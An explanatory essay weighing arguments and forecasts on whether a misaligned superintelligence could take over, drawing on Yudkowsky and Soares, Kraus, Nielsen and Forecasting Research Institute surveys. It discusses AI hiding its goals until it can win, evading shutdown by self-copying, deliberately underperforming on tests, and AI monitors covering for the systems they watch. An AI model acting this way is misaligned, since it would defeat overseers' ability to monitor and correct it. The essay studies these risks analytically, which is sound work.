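Suppose someone is 80% sure that a superintelligence would win, and would become 90% sure if an AI escaped from a secure test network next year. If they think an escape has a 50% chance, they have to drop to 70% if the year passes without one. If they wouldn't lower their estimate, they can't count an escape as support. The same rule applies to an optimist who treats every uneventful year as evidence of safety.

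### Is the prediction of safety any easier to test?

Defenders reply that the rival prediction has the same problem. An optimist and a pessimist could both expect AI to become steadily more capable and to behave well until superintelligence arrives. They would disagree only about what happens next, so no earlier evidence would favour either of them.

Critics answer that a single takeover would refute "humans will keep control", but no number of years without one can refute "AI will take over one day". This is true, but the refutation would come too late to help anyone. Years without a takeover do count against a forecast with dates. If one person gives a takeover a 10% chance every year and another gives it 0.1%, twenty years without one favour the second forecast by about eight to one. However, years in which no superintelligence exists are almost no evidence about whether one would win.

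Defenders also point out that they expected very capable AI when most people did not. They deserve credit for that, but their prediction supports only premise 1, and an optimist who predicted the same progress deserves the same credit.

### Claims that people can test only late

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI, but the ideas have to work on the stronger AI. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered Barnett and colleagues line by line, applies this to current models, arguing that it is no surprise they don't try to take over, since none of them could succeed or survive without humans.

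A claim isn't false just because we can't fully test it until late. But we can usually run earlier or smaller tests of other claims like this. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years can also predict where it will appear in the sky next month. Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, but we know what one bomb did to Hiroshima.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to provide tests like these, because they see a continuum between powerless agents and agents that could easily take over. They place Microsoft in the middle because nobody can easily switch it off, but it can't conquer the world. If AI systems pass through a similar stage, people can see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners once they matured, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that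 dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

The dragons do illustrate a real difficulty, since a patient AI would do nothing suspicious during the middle stage. But it would have to judge accurately when it could win. Systems that tried too early would fail, and people could study those attempts. Patience would also hide an AI's goals better than its abilities, because its makers have commercial reasons to measure and use those abilities. If progress were gradual, it would therefore be easier to test whether AI could take over than whether it wants to.

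One reader of Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence on empirical evidence. People can judge an argument by checking its premises and logic, as Carlsmith and Grace do, but one of the premises here, the scaling premise, is an empirical claim.

### An unsettled question in the Lawfare review

In the Lawfare review, Kraus treats whether the AI would succeed as a separate question that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans facing such an AI to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus sees each obstacle that Sable, the AI in their scenario, overcomes as a place where people could have stopped it. Researchers could treat reasoning they can't read as a warning sign. The company could guard the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and biology labs could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could read everything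 a more capable AI writes.

There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these agents to side with one another. Kraus answers that making AI loyal may be easier than they think, and that even imperfect success might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. This is consistent with Premise 2, which is only that some of the AI is misaligned.

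Kraus also objects that the rest of the world hardly reacts in the story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Real governments have already begun to react to advanced AI. In June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This supports Kraus's objection, although keeping foreigners away from a model is much easier than controlling one that resists.

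Kraus doesn't conclude that humans would win, but thinks it is far too early for sceptics to say they have won the argument. Someone could agree with the whole review and give the AI either a 20% or an 80% chance of winning, because calling the question unsettled doesn't imply a probability.

### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

People who doubt the danger often ask for a convincing account of how it would happen. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to give such an account. He is writing about extinction, but the paradoxes apply to a takeover too.

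According to the first, a scenario detailed enough to convince people may be dangerous to publish. The best evidence that anyone could cheaply build an antimatter bomb would be working instructions, but publishing them would create the danger. Nielsen therefore thinks people should welcome the vagueness of such warnings, though he understands why critics find it frustrating.

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives a real example of how even a hint can be dangerous. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was so simple that he would not describe it. After McPhee published this remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs for homemade nuclear weapons.

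If researchers keep takeover scenarios secret, the lack of a published one is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a workable pathway exists, and researchers have a 90% chance of finding it but only a 10% chance of publishing it if they do. The public then has a 9% chance of seeing it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a pathway existed should lower that estimate only to about 48% if none is published.

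But secrecy can't raise the estimate of how likely a takeover is. Nielsen says the paradoxes hold whether the fears are "well-founded or total baloney". A fraudster selling a perpetual-motion machine also has reasons not to let anyone look inside. Taylor's remark was credible because he had designed real bombs, and nobody has comparable experience of AI takeovers.

The first paradox is a good reason to leave the recipe for a virus out of a takeover scenario, but a poor reason to leave out the politics. Much of a scenario involves no weapon design. A writer could explain how an AI would keep its power stations running, or why officials would go on trusting it, without giving a terrorist much help. *AI 2027* openly describes many steps of this kind. Someone who knew of a dangerous pathway could also show it in confidence to independent reviewers, who would publish only their verdict.

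The second paradox is that a strong enough warning tends to prevent what it predicts. If someone in the early 1940s had shown convincingly that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. So if humans keep control of AI, people may never know whether the warnings worked or the danger was never real. A forecast is easier to judge if the forecaster states what they assume people will do. Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make.

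The third paradox is that any pathway people can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence. This goes too far, because people can describe steps they couldn't carry out. For example, anyone can describe an AI that finds a flaw in every bank's software, and readers can then ask whether such an AI is possible. The paradox does explain why scenarios so often disappoint readers, who wonder why nobody prevents the ordinary steps and find the superhuman ones implausible.

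### What forecasters and experts estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked several groups to estimate the risk. Its 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its 2026 survey asked a panel of experts to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030.

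| Year | Who answered | Event by 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 30 AI experts | The same | 12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% |
| 2022 | 29 AI experts | The same | 3% |
| 2023 | 11 sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
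| 2023 | 11 concerned experts | The same | 20% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, assuming rapid progress | The same | 10% |

These figures depend not only on whether a misaligned superintelligence would win, but also on whether anyone builds a superintelligence by 2100 and what its goals are. Someone who was certain it would win, but put the chance that it would exist and try at 1 in 800, would report about 0.12%. The events being forecast also differ from a takeover. A bloodless takeover wouldn't count as a catastrophe that killed 10% of people, but a plague that a terrorist engineered with AI might.

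Other surveys use much lower thresholds. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years.

The results also depend on who is asked. Of the experts in the 2022 tournament, 42% had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so nobody knows how accurate they are about 2100. Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to wording. In a survey included in the tournament's report, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question changed.

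### Why the two sides don't converge

The 22 people in the 2023 collaboration had eight weeks to change one another's minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned expert spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics and the concerned experts agreed about much of premise 1. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often it would have lethal goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and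 the median concerned expert expected this in 2045. Many sceptics therefore expected something like a loss of human control eventually, though this could happen peacefully and with people's consent.

*Why They Disagree* reaches a compatible result by a different method. It uses language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, and then finds where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain if the pair settled all their others. In the version of the study revised in September 2026, the results for existential risk were as follows:

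| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So although the speakers often mention present facts and values, they disagree about them less than one would expect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative ones, as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and says there would be no second chance after a failure.

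The study covers only what people said on one podcast, and language models did most of the sorting. Still, evidence can settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, though much of it may not be available soon. In the 2023 collaboration, the answer to one of the best questions that would be resolved by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

### Who carries the burden of proof

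The evidence is incomplete, and people disagree about which side has to prove its case. Thorstad demands strong evidence for extraordinary claims. He applies this standard mainly to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because such rapid growth, sustained for so long, would be very unusual.

Bayes' rule makes this demand precise. The odds of a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach even odds, someone who starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true, while someone who starts at 1 in 5 needs evidence only four times more likely.

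Much therefore depends on the starting point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned experts started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Each group could see the other as making the extraordinary claim. The comparison with animals has the weaknesses described earlier, but history before superintelligence is also a doubtful guide to what happens after it.

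Sceptics also make claims that they must defend. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that academics have seldom set out the sceptical case rigorously. They examine the popular argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, partly by attracting investment to AI. They find no evidence that such talk caused the surge in investment, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

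Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but that nobody has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely. On that view, someone who calls a takeover nearly certain has to rule out most of the ways humans might keep control, while someone who calls it negligible has to rule out most of the ways humans might lose control. Neither can establish their claim just by saying that the other side hasn't proved its case.

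For decisions, the burden of proof also depends on the proposed action. S.K. argues that if superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, people should reduce the 20% before building it. Kraus says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. By the cost-benefit rule given at the start, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of a takeover exceeds *C* / (*r* × *L*). For example, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk and costs a ten-thousandth as much as a takeover is worth taking if that probability exceeds 0.1%. If it costs a hundredth as much, the probability has to exceed 10%.

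Measures with few drawbacks, such as better monitoring, therefore need much less proof than a worldwide halt to AI research, which could delay new medicines and other large benefits. Barnett and colleagues' objections count heavily against near-certainty and the policies that depend on it, but much less against precautions with few drawbacks.

### Observations that could move both sides

Some evidence about who would win could arrive before any AI tried to take over:

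| What to watch | An AI victory looks likelier if | It looks less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown in realistic tests | It still can't after years of further progress |
| Attack and defence | AI attackers beat people who have slightly weaker AI | Weaker AI is enough to hold them off |
| Long-term strategy | Firms run by AI keep pulling ahead of firms run by people with AI tools | The advantage fades over several years |
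| New technology | AI needs far fewer experiments than human researchers | It needs nearly as many |
| Loyalty of other AI | AI monitors cover up for the systems they watch | They reliably report them |
| Response to warnings | Governments do little after a serious accident | They quickly restrict the systems responsible |

The collaboration found that the independence test would matter to both groups. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned experts would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing.

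Contests between attackers and defenders would test the scaling premise most directly. Researchers could vary the capability and computing power of each side's AI and see how the results change. If a tenfold advantage in resources reliably protected a defender with a less capable AI, that would be a reason for optimism, but if the advantage stopped mattering once the attacker was intelligent enough, the result would support the pessimists.

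In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event would test how governments respond to a serious accident. Some forecasters expected warning events like this to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happened.

None of these observations would be conclusive. An AI that wanted power might deliberately do badly in tests, and a government that handled a careless system well might still fail against one that was planning ahead. People can at least write down beforehand how much each result would change their view, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The participants in the 2023 collaboration did this for a set of questions, most of which will have answers in 2030.
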